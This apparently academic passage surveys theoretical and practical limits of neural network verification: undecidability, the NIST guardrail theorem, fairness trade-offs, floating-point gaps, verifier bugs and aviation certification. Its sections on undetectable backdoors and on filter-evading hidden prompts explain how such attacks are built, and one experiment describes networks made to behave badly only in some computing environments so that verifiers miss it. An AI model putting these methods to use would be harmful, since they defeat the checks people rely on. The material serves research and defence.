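The barrier applies only to methods that treat units separately and do not split the problem into cases. In the example, a method that considers the two units together can get the exact bound of 2. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* lists such multi-unit methods and quadratic constraints as ways past the barrier, though both need more computation. Branch and bound also gets past it, as in the earlier proof that y ≤ 2.5.

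### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns whether an algorithm exists at all, whereas NP-completeness concerns how long one takes. If some programs have a given property of what they compute and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

For example, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever outputs "unsafe". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, discards P's output, and then outputs "unsafe". The new program outputs "unsafe" exactly when P stops, so an algorithm that detected this could also determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

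Rice's theorem does not apply to feed-forward networks. Its proof needs programs that might run forever, and a feed-forward network always stops after a fixed number of steps. A deployed network also has a finite number of possible inputs, so checking them all would eventually end, though it would take impractically long. A small colour photograph, for example, has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible photographs.

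Bollig proves that a verification algorithm exists for theoretical ReLU networks on real numbers, even though they have infinitely many possible inputs. One can write both the network and the property as a formula about sums and comparisons of real numbers, and an algorithm can decide whether any such formula is true.

Other kinds of network are harder to verify. Bollig shows that if units may also use smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, verification in general is equivalent to a problem Alfred Tarski posed about arithmetic with exponentials, which Bollig describes as open. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time while updating an internal state. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some sequence, of any length, scores at least one half. This is because recurrent networks can imitate probabilistic automata, simple random machines for which the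 same question is undecidable. This obstacle disappears if sequences have at most 1,000 items, because one can then write out all the steps as an ordinary feed-forward network.

Rice's theorem applies to the programs that an AI agent writes if the agent can write any program. A checker can still reject every program it cannot prove safe, though it will also reject some safe ones. The theorem implies only that no checker can accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one. The agent's developers can also stop each program after ten seconds, which makes many questions about it decidable.

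### The NIST result on guardrails

NIST, the US standards agency, announced in June 2026 that a mathematical proof showed there would always be some way to prompt an AI system to ignore its rules. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The result appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* as *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), and the preprint (Vassilev, 2025) sets out the full argument.

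Chaitin's version is about how far one can compress a string of symbols. A short program can print a million zeros, but for a million random coin tosses there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself. The length of the shortest program that outputs a string x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). Chaitin proved that for any sound proof system there is a number n such that the system cannot prove K(x) > n for any particular x, even though the inequality holds for infinitely many strings.

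Suppose a system could prove of some string that its complexity is over a billion bits. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves such a statement, and print the string. The program needs to contain only the rules of the proof system and the number one billion, so a million bits should be ample. The string would then have a million-bit description, which contradicts what the system proved.

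Vassilev's theorem is that, for any checker, there is a truth about the prompts a policy blocks that the checker cannot confirm. In the proof, this truth is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a blocked prompt, so the theorem is Chaitin's result applied to blocked prompts. The checker cannot confirm that x is hard to compress. The proof does not show that the checker fails to recognise x as harmful, or that x, which the policy blocks by definition, gets past the guardrails.

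The theorem does not support the preprint's conclusion, repeated in NIST's summary, that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A chatbot that refuses every prompt is a counterexample. The theorem holds for it because some of the prompts it blocks are hard to compress, yet no prompt gets past it. A more useful example is a help desk that answers 500 approved questions and refuses anything else.

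Vassilev gives a second theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a list that marks each one as allowed or blocked would be a finite set of rules without gaps. Nobody could write such a list, and people would disagree about many entries, but it is logically possible. The proof is also flawed because, in one of its two cases, the statement about x is false for every blocked prompt, yet Vassilev treats the checker's failure to confirm it as support for a theorem about truths.

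Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives a cleaner version. Let x be the record of one interaction with an AI system, and let P(x) mean that the system's output complied with the policy. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, no sound proof system can prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

This is correct, but Hasan infers from it that no verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity. The combined statement is unprovable because of its second half, and P(x) alone may be easy to prove. In the boiler example from the previous section, the setting must not exceed 60°C. The record of one interaction might contain a million random sensor digits and a setting of 45°C. A proof system may be unable to prove that the digits are hard to compress, but it can easily prove that 45 is less than 60. Hasan also recommends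 attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which would be impossible for complex interactions if P(x) were unprovable for them.

NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and planning to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice does not depend on the theorem. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded, which is much better evidence than the theorem against relying on a fixed set of guardrails.

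*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem closer to NIST's conclusion. Under cryptographic assumptions, it shows that for some language models no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Roughly, an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. A developer could still refuse every prompt the filter can't read, which would block some harmless ones, or give the filter as much computing power as the model.

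### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a company that pays an outsider to train a network. The outsider delivers one that works well but has a backdoor. With a secret key, the outsider can slightly alter any input to make the network give whatever answer they want.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The outsider adds a part to the network that reads a message and a signature from tiny details of the input, such as the last binary digit of each colour value. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer the outsider chose, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

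A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two networks differ, so no efficient test that only runs the network can detect the backdoor. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which is true if and only if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all modern cryptography depends on this assumption. A tester who examines the weights might still find the signature checker.

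Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights. It works for a training method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer computes cosines of random combinations of the inputs and training adjusts only the final layer. The outsider chooses the supposedly random weights so that they line up with a secret direction. Moving an input a small step in that direction shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the network's answer.

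To detect this, a tester would have to distinguish the doctored weights from untampered random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can do so, which amounts to assuming that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Cryptographers have reason to believe this, because a fast solution would give a fast quantum algorithm for long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

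The result also limits verifiers. Suppose a fast, sound verifier could prove local robustness for half of the honest networks of this kind. It could never do so for a backdoored network, where every input has a nearby input with a different answer. One could therefore detect backdoors by checking how often the verifier succeeded, which contradicts the theorem. If the assumption is right, a fast, sound verifier must fail on nearly all the honest networks too, even those that are robust.

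This result applies to networks trained by that method, distances large enough to include the outsider's changes, and fast verifiers. A slow, complete verifier could eventually find the backdoor. Any certificate a sound verifier produces remains valid, even if the network came from a malicious source. The company could defeat this construction by generating the random weights itself. It could also deploy a smoothed version of the network, whose certificates cover any of the outsider's changes within the certified radius.

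### Fairness measures that conflict

A network can fail to be fair by some measure even with unlimited data and computing power. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a simple version of this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), after a dispute about Compas, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that the score's false positive rate was much higher for black defendants than for white ones. The company behind Compas replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

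Let p be a group's base rate, the share of people who go on to reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people:

- the network correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × N people
- it wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N people

By the definition of PPV, the number wrongly flagged is also (1 − PPV)/PPV times the number correctly flagged. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by (1 − p) × N gives

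FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates generally have to differ. Suppose PPV is 80% and FNR is 20% in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
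| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. No training method can change this ratio while the positive predictive value, the false negative rate and the base rates stay the same, unless the network never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

A similar calculation shows why the lender from the fairness section, which had equal error rates, could not also have equal approval rates. A group's approval rate is

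p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

where p is now the share who would repay. With equal error rates and different base rates, two groups have equal approval rates only if 1 − FNR equals FPR. In that case, people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would not.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for networks that output a probability. They required calibration in each group. They also required the average score of people who reoffend to be the same in both groups, and likewise for people who do not. Call these two averages a and b. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

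p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

Rearranging gives (1 − p) × b = p × (1 − a). Unless prediction is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0), this equation determines p from a and b, so two groups with the same a and b must have the same base rate.

All these theorems require exact equality, and in practice people usually accept small differences. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that allowing a small margin makes many models acceptable under measures that seem incompatible, and they found such models for real datasets. Take the two groups in the table, with base rates of 50% and 20%, and allow gaps of up to ten percentage points. A network could have these rates:

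| | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 85% | 75% | 10 |
| False negative rate | 25% | 15% | 10 |
| False positive rate | 13% | 7% | 6 |

Whether any network can achieve these rates depends on how predictable reoffending is from the data. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If all three of their conditions nearly hold, either the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. How far the predictions can be from perfect depends on how much deviation from the conditions is allowed and on how far apart the base rates are.

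Gaps can also be small because the network flags almost no one. Suppose it misses 96% of reoffenders in both groups, and PPV is still 80%. The false positive rates are then 1% and 0.25%, so a certificate that no gap exceeds one percentage point would be valid.

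## Experiments that test verified networks and their verifiers

Suppose a verifier reports that a network is robust around a photograph, but the deployed network misclassifies a slightly altered copy. If the copy lies outside the certified region, the proof does not cover it. If it lies inside, recomputing the network's output in exact arithmetic can identify the source of the error. If the exact output is also wrong, the verifier's result is incorrect. If the exact output is right, the proof holds for the theoretical network, but the deployed network computes something different.

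### Why the order of additions matters

Double precision, a standard number format, keeps 53 significant binary digits. Just above 2⁵³, which is about nine quadrillion, it can represent only even whole numbers, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. A computer that works from left to right therefore gets

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

but if it does the subtraction first, it gets

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

The effect is much smaller for numbers of ordinary size. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in double precision gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on the order.

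Each unit in a network adds up a long list of numbers. The order of addition depends on the software library, the hardware, and how many inputs the network processes at once. Parallel processors may change this order from one run to the next. The deployed network is therefore a different function from the theoretical one, and it may give different outputs for the same input.

### Misclassified images inside proved regions

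Jia and Rinard (2020) showed early on that this matters in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on two small networks, one for handwritten digits and the other for CIFAR-10 photographs. For each network, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust and adjusted the brightness until the proof only just succeeded. They then searched the proved region for an image that the network, as actually run, would misclassify.

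They ran each network with five standard routines for convolution, the main operation in image classifiers. They found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and routine (16 of 160 for the digits and 66 of 160 for the photographs). The routine with the largest rounding errors, which is also fast, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard chose borderline cases, so their result does not mean that a quarter of all certificates are false. In the hardest case where their search succeeded, the correct class's score had started only 0.00032 above the next highest. They also tried CROWN, a faster verifier that uses linear bounds. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the borderline versions, so its looser bounds acted as a safety margin. That margin is not guaranteed, because Jia and Rinard also got false proofs from CROWN when they could choose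 the network as well as the image.

Jia and Rinard reject the fix of proving robustness at a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because a network can magnify a tiny rounding error into a large difference between scores.

Rounding could have caused these failures in two ways. The solver inside MIPVerify rounds its own arithmetic, so its result may have been wrong for the theoretical network. Or its result may have been correct, but rounding made the deployed network behave differently from the theoretical one.

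### A correct bound on the wrong function

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, focused on the second possibility. They considered verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly, usually by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval always contains the exact output, but they proved that it may not contain the deployed network's output.

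A sum of four numbers is enough to show why. Suppose the verifier computes

1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³

from left to right. Every intermediate result is a number that double precision can represent, so there is nothing to round, and the interval contains only the exact answer, 2. Now suppose the deployed network starts with 2⁵³. Adding 1 changes nothing, adding 1 again changes nothing, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0. The verifier has bounded the exact output perfectly, and the deployed output is outside the bound.

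The theorem covers any environment that uses standard floating-point arithmetic and could add the numbers in any order. The linear bounds and zonotopes described earlier have the same problem because, for a plain sum, they reduce to interval arithmetic or something close to it.

Szász and colleagues also proved that if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the deployed network, with the same precision and rounding, its interval contains the deployed output. In the example, a verifier that started with 2⁵³ would get an interval from 0 to 4. But if the deployed order is unknown, the verifier would need to find an order that gives the lowest or highest possible result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always work, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

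Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including MIPVerify and two of the methods on which α,β-CROWN is built, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. The test networks were altered versions of a robustly trained digit classifier. They designed each one to work normally in some computing environments and misclassify almost everything in others, with no change to the images. The switch depended on numerical precision in two versions and on the order of additions in three. Wherever the bad behaviour appeared, accuracy on test images fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. For the order tests, they ran the networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes.

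| What the bad behaviour depended on | Environments where it appeared | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | all with the chosen precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easy test | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, harder test | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hardest test | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

In the easy test, processing ten images at a time instead of one on the same graphics processor raised one network's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. The failures on precision are the most worrying result, because developers routinely run networks at both precisions. The result of the hardest test is less worrying because the bad behaviour never appeared in practice, but a sound verifier for deployed networks would still have to detect it.

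Szász and colleagues built these networks to mislead, so the results do not measure how often certificates fail for networks built in good faith. They matter most to someone who receives a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to decide whether to use it. The previous section described backdoors that no efficient test can find, and noted that a sound certificate remains valid even for a network from a malicious source. But that certificate applies to the theoretical network, and the deployed network may behave quite differently.

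### Making the proof fit the deployed network

Jia and Rinard propose quantisation as a remedy for rounding errors. Suppose a network's weights and unit outputs are all multiples of 0.1. Every product of a weight and an output is then a multiple of 0.01, and so is every sum of these products. If no implementation makes an error above 0.004 in a sum, rounding each sum to the nearest hundredth gives the exact answer on any machine. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit.

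Binarised networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1, are the extreme case of quantisation. The verification competition's traffic-sign benchmark includes three. Two of them keep some ordinary parameters and classify 95% to 96% of German signs correctly. The third has only binary parameters and gets 81.54%, although its input images are also smaller. Exact arithmetic does not make a network robust, either. In 2026, α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the benchmark's 45 robustness properties, and no tool proved any.

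A second remedy is to keep the deployment environment fixed and have the verifier model it exactly. This requires software that always adds numbers in the same order, and *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural network computations run by others, notes that such software is slower and takes considerable engineering. The certificate would also need to state which implementations it covers, because replacing the graphics card could invalidate it.

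The verifier could instead prove a margin. If rounding can change each class score by at most E, it can change the gap between two scores by at most 2E, so a proof that the correct class always leads by more than 2E also covers the deployed network. Finding a reliable E that is small enough to be useful is difficult. TAO combines guaranteed error limits with tighter ones estimated from measurements, and only the guaranteed limits would be suitable for a proof.

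### Wrong answers at the competition

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming bugs. At the 2025 competition, the organisers counted incorrect answers under two rules. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it violated the specification when the organisers ran the network themselves, while the other also accepted one that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth.

| Tool | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, tolerance of a millionth |
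|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The other two tools, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, had no errors under either rule. SobolBox is a special case because it searches for the extremes of a network's output by sampling, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

Every tool in the table lost exactly as many accepted proofs as it gained errors, so all the additional errors were "proved" answers that conflicted with another tool's near-miss counterexample. Some of those proofs may have been correct. For example, the two-unit network from the section on proofs never outputs more than 2, but it outputs exactly 2 at (1, 0). With the tolerance, (1, 0) would count as a counterexample to the true statement y ≤ 2.

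The organisers considered a tolerance because some counterexamples violated the specification on one machine and satisfied it on another. Kaulen and colleagues report that they had not noticed this in earlier years. These were ordinary benchmark networks, so at least in borderline cases, the difference between theoretical and deployed networks can change a verdict even without tampering.

Under the stricter rules of 2026, Agate, a new tool, had 955 errors, and its developer found a last-minute bug that had produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 errors, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with AI, had none. These totals include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. All 14 of SuperSimple's errors and CORA's single error came from the benchmark of logic puzzles, where the organisers know the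 right answers.

Errors are harder to detect when nobody knows the correct answer. In the 2026 results published by Ladner and colleagues, ACT finished tenth overall but reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT's method may be better, or the tool may have a bug. In 2023, Marabou also reported proofs for this entire benchmark, but they were unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

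### Hidden counterexamples

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created *SoundnessBench* to test whether verifiers claim to have proved properties that are false. They trained 26 small networks, each with known counterexamples that the usual attacks fail to find. They then discarded every counterexample that strong attacks could find, which left 206. A verifier that outputs "proved" for an instance with one of these counterexamples is wrong.

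Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "proved" ten of these false statements when they split cases by the signs of units. All ten involved average pooling, which replaces each small patch of an image with its average. The two tools share a software library that treated the patches as if they never overlapped. When they did overlap, it computed wrong bounds without warning, a bug the library's developers have fixed. Agreement between two tools is therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct if the tools rely on the same code.

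The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs of 29 false statements, 19 of them about vision transformers. Its developers suspect that the connection to an external solver caused the errors, but the exact cause is unknown. The 2024 version and PyRAT reported no false proofs, although neither could run the transformers. PyRAT also found none of the hidden counterexamples, so it reached no verdict on any instance it could run.

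The competition now includes a version of this test. In 2026, NeuralSAT made eight of its errors on it, and α,β-CROWN made its only one. A tool that passes may still have bugs that these networks do not trigger.

### Proofs that a simpler program can check

A more systematic remedy is to make the verifier write out its proof instead of trusting its answer. Marabou can do this using the fact that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some combination of them adds up to an obvious contradiction (Farkas' lemma).

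The proof that the two-unit network outputs at most 2.5 shows how this works. When z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0, the output is x₁ + x₂. A counterexample would need

x₁ + x₂ > 2.5, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1

Adding the last two constraints gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. The verifier only has to record the case and how many times to count each constraint, which here is once. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that the cases cover every input and that the constraints in each case add up to a contradiction. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or found the combinations.

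The checker also has to be correct. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors. Researchers have written another checker in Imandra, a language that lets them prove it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as the first certified proof checker for neural networks. The paper also describes verifying a mature verifier directly as close to infeasible.

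*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the core of the verifier VeRAPAk, which divides the input region into pieces, works correctly and always finishes. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that prove or refute the property on each piece.

Size is the main obstacle to checkable proofs. *PICID* (2025) reports that only a handful of verifiers can produce proofs, and that the one formally verified checker lacks basic optimisations, which limits it to small networks. PICID writes proofs in a standard format that existing checkers can read. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortened proofs by 37% to 82% on average, and cut the time to check them by 30% to 88%. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes splitting a proof into two parts.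 The first shows that a simplified network has the property, and the second shows that the simplified network's possible outputs include all those of the original.

The competition's organisers hope to eventually require checkable proofs. These would expose bugs like the one in the pooling code, but a proof that assumes exact real-number arithmetic does not cover the rounding in a deployed network.

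### Rotation, blur and weather

Dimming a photograph by half a percent changes no colour value by more than 1.3 steps out of 255, so a certificate for changes of up to 2/255 covers it. Most everyday changes are far larger. Where a dark area with a value of 50 meets a bright one with a value of 200, a slight blur that averages each pixel with its left and right neighbours raises the dark pixel at the boundary to 100, a change of 50 steps. A thin fog that mixes in 10% white changes a value of 100 by about 15 steps. Anyone can check whether a certificate covers an altered photograph by comparing the largest change to any colour value with the certified limit.

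Certificates also carry over poorly between measures of distance. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and a certificate for changes of up to two steps per value covers moving all of them by two steps, a Euclidean change of 0.43. It does not cover moving a single value by three steps, although that is a Euclidean change of only 0.012.

A network trained to resist small pixel changes might handle blur or fog better or worse than an ordinary one. The certificate does not establish which, so developers have to measure it.

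Verifiers can also certify some of these changes directly. One competition benchmark joins a digit classifier to an image generator that slants the digits. In 2026, six tools solved all 72 instances, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other eight. Each proof covers a range of slanted versions of one digit, as drawn by the generator. The benchmark for small camera movements, described earlier, is similar. Neither benchmark compares these results with ordinary pixel certificates for the same networks, so neither measures how much protection carries over from one kind of certificate to the other.

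## Guarantees compared with deployed systems

The previous section's experiments used networks that nobody depended on, but aviation regulators, welfare offices and employers have to decide about systems that affect people. Their experience can show how a system failed, but not how often certificates prevent failures. This is because journalists and auditors mostly investigate systems in trouble, and there is no incident to investigate when engineers fix a network before release.

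### A network that estimates a bearing's remaining life

In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a study of how formal methods could help approve machine learning in aviation. Their example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* explains that the estimates are for maintenance on the ground.

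Collins also gave the problem to the verification competition, as three networks of different sizes that read sensor measurements taken over a period of time. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, expressed the requirements for the estimator as formal properties. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds:

- Robustness: if between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by up to a set amount, which ranges from 5% to 40%, the estimate stays about the same.
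- Monotonicity: if the readings shift by 5% to 20% in a direction that indicates more wear, the estimate does not rise.
- If-then: if the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for the other 17. The counterexamples do not show that the estimator is dangerous, because some of the permitted changes are large. If a bearing's vibration really rose by 40%, a good estimator should probably change its answer.

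The proofs do not show that the estimates are accurate either. An estimator that estimated 500 hours for every bearing would satisfy every robustness and monotonicity property. Only the if-then properties could rule it out, for example by requiring an estimate below 100 hours when vibration is very strong.

The first two kinds of property were also checked only near particular points. The engineers wanted the estimator to be stable and monotone everywhere. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced each of these requirements with a set of local ones around the points in the test dataset. Suppose two test bearings have vibration levels of 1 and 2. Proofs for changes of 5% would cover levels from 0.95 to 1.05 and from 1.9 to 2.1, but not a level of 1.5. Kirov and colleagues left bounding the error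 of this approximation to future work.

Little would depend on these proofs even if an airline used the network. Health monitoring can earn "maintenance credit", which lets it count towards an aircraft's required maintenance. According to *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026), this credit is limited to tasks that don't affect safety, and the rules for assuring the software are "still being written". The paper proposes a simpler kind of model for the same job, one that a solver could analyse without approximation. The paper also states that nobody has yet run a solver on this model, so its properties remain unproved.

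### Proof as one kind of evidence among several

Ordinary aviation software must pass tests that exercise all its code, and engineers must be able to trace each part of the code to a requirement. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by a Collins engineer, explains why neither check works for neural networks. Tests can easily reach 100% of a network's code without revealing unintended behaviour, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

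A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on a replacement since 2019. The document has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. Cofer outlined the process as it stood in 2023:

| Step | What developers have to show | What a proof can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The data are complete and represent the conditions of use | Very little |
| Checking the trained network | It generalises, and is stable and robust | Proofs over regions of inputs |
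| Writing the software | The code does what the design requires | Ordinary program verification |
| Installing it | The software on the actual hardware keeps the trained network's properties | Bounds on rounding errors |

The last step addresses the gap between theoretical and deployed networks. Cofer uses "stability" for small changes around training points, which is close to what research papers call local robustness. In the outline, "robustness" refers to inputs near the edge of the conditions the system is designed for.

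The standard is late. In August 2025, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, due on December 31.

EASA is preparing its own rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. It already has a concept paper with objectives for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and ForMuLA concluded that formal methods can help meet some of these objectives. A second project, MLEAP, examined whether training data are representative and whether networks generalise and are robust. EASA says MLEAP's findings will support the rulemaking.

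Cofer suggests that some neural networks could be approved without a formal proof. A network whose failure would have only minor effects could be approved as a "black box", mostly on the basis of tests. For more critical uses, he would at first allow only networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs. Their developers would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour, using formal methods, traditional mathematics or extremely dense testing.

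Dense testing is an alternative to formal proof for the smallest systems. Suppose a fuel gauge has three inputs, and the software rounds each to one of 100 levels before the network receives it. Engineers can then run all one million possible inputs on the actual hardware. This guarantees as much as a proof and also covers the hardware's rounding errors. Ten such inputs would have 10²⁰ combinations, which is too many to test.

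Cofer concluded that complex networks could not yet meet the objectives. This excludes most vision systems, although neural networks are best at perception. Verification results have improved since then, but they still concern small changes to particular images.

Collins has also used verification to find faults. Cofer reports that engineers applied Marabou, the verifier descended from Reluplex, to a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But they found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. A fault like this may occur in too few situations for ordinary tests to find.

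A separate demonstration placed a monitor and a backup planner around a collision-avoidance network, much like the fallback controllers described earlier. The engineers tested this setup on a network they had deliberately made defective.

Outside aviation, the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It does not cover fairness. A supplier who cites the standard is describing how it assessed robustness, so a buyer still has to ask which property the supplier proved, over which inputs and for which version of the network.

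*Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code* (2023) is a case study from CERN, the particle physics laboratory, of a neural network controller for a real industrial application. The network runs on a programmable logic controller, a type of computer common in factories. The researchers checked the controller's code directly and also analysed the network with nnenum and Z3. Checking the code narrows the gap between the theoretical network and the deployed one. Like ForMuLA, the study covers verification but not how the system performed over years of service. Finding out whether certificates prevent accidents would require comparing certified and uncertified networks doing similar work over a long period.

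### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Staff in Amsterdam investigate some welfare applications before approving them, and the city built an algorithm called Smart Check to help decide which ones. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists three assessments of its effects, including one on data protection.

Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city gave them several versions of the algorithm, along with data on how it had evaluated real applicants. The city had been trying hard to be fair. Few such cases are so well documented.

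The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each factor so that staff can see what raised a score. *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a critical commentary from The Digital Speaker, says the model used 15 criteria, none of them sensitive. If so, Smart Check automatically passed the fairness section's flip test for sex and nationality.

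Early tests nevertheless showed bias against migrants and men. The city responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the files contain 1,000 foreign applicants, 400 of whom made unlawful claims, and 1,000 Dutch applicants, 200 of whom did. A model trained on these files can learn to treat traits common among foreign applicants as warning signs. To prevent this, the city could count each unlawful foreign case as 0.75 of a case and each unlawful Dutch case as 1.5, and adjust the lawful cases to keep each group's total at 1,000. Both groups then have 300 unlawful cases, and nationality by itself no longer predicts the outcome.

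The city then tried the revised model on live applications. According to The Digital Speaker, the bias had reversed and was now against Dutch nationals and women. The reporters' own summary, on the Rainforest Journalism Fund website, says that some biases, "including against women", remained in the pilot. The two accounts differ on whether the bias against women was new, but both report it after the correction. MIT Technology Review reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective. The city abandoned it, and the end date listed in the register is September 2023.

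Fairness on past cases did not carry over to new applicants, contrary to what had been assumed. Reweighting removes a pattern from old files, but the result might not hold for later ones.

The correction may be the wrong size for the new applicants. Suppose the old files made foreign applicants look ten points riskier than they were, and the weights removed those ten points. If an uncorrected model would have overstated the risk of new foreign applicants by only four points, the same correction makes them look six points too safe. Dutch applicants are then more likely to be wrongly investigated. This could explain a reversal like Amsterdam's, though other causes are possible.

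Another problem is that a city learns whether a claim is unlawful only by investigating it. Suppose 10% of claims are unlawful among both foreign and Dutch applicants, but staff investigate 400 out of 1,000 foreign applicants and only 100 out of 1,000 Dutch ones. If they choose at random within each group, they find 40 unlawful claims among the foreign applicants and 10 among the Dutch. A dataset that counts every uninvestigated claim as lawful would then make foreign applicants look four times as likely to break the rules. As with the arrest records in the fairness section, a fairness measure based on these labels would contain the same error.

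Chance can also affect the measured gap between groups. If a pilot includes 500 lawful applicants of each sex, and the model wrongly flags 12% of the women and 8% of the men, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.3 to 7.7 percentage points. Tests before the pilot are subject to the same uncertainty, so a model can look fair in the tests and unfair in the pilot, or the reverse, even if the applicants have not changed.

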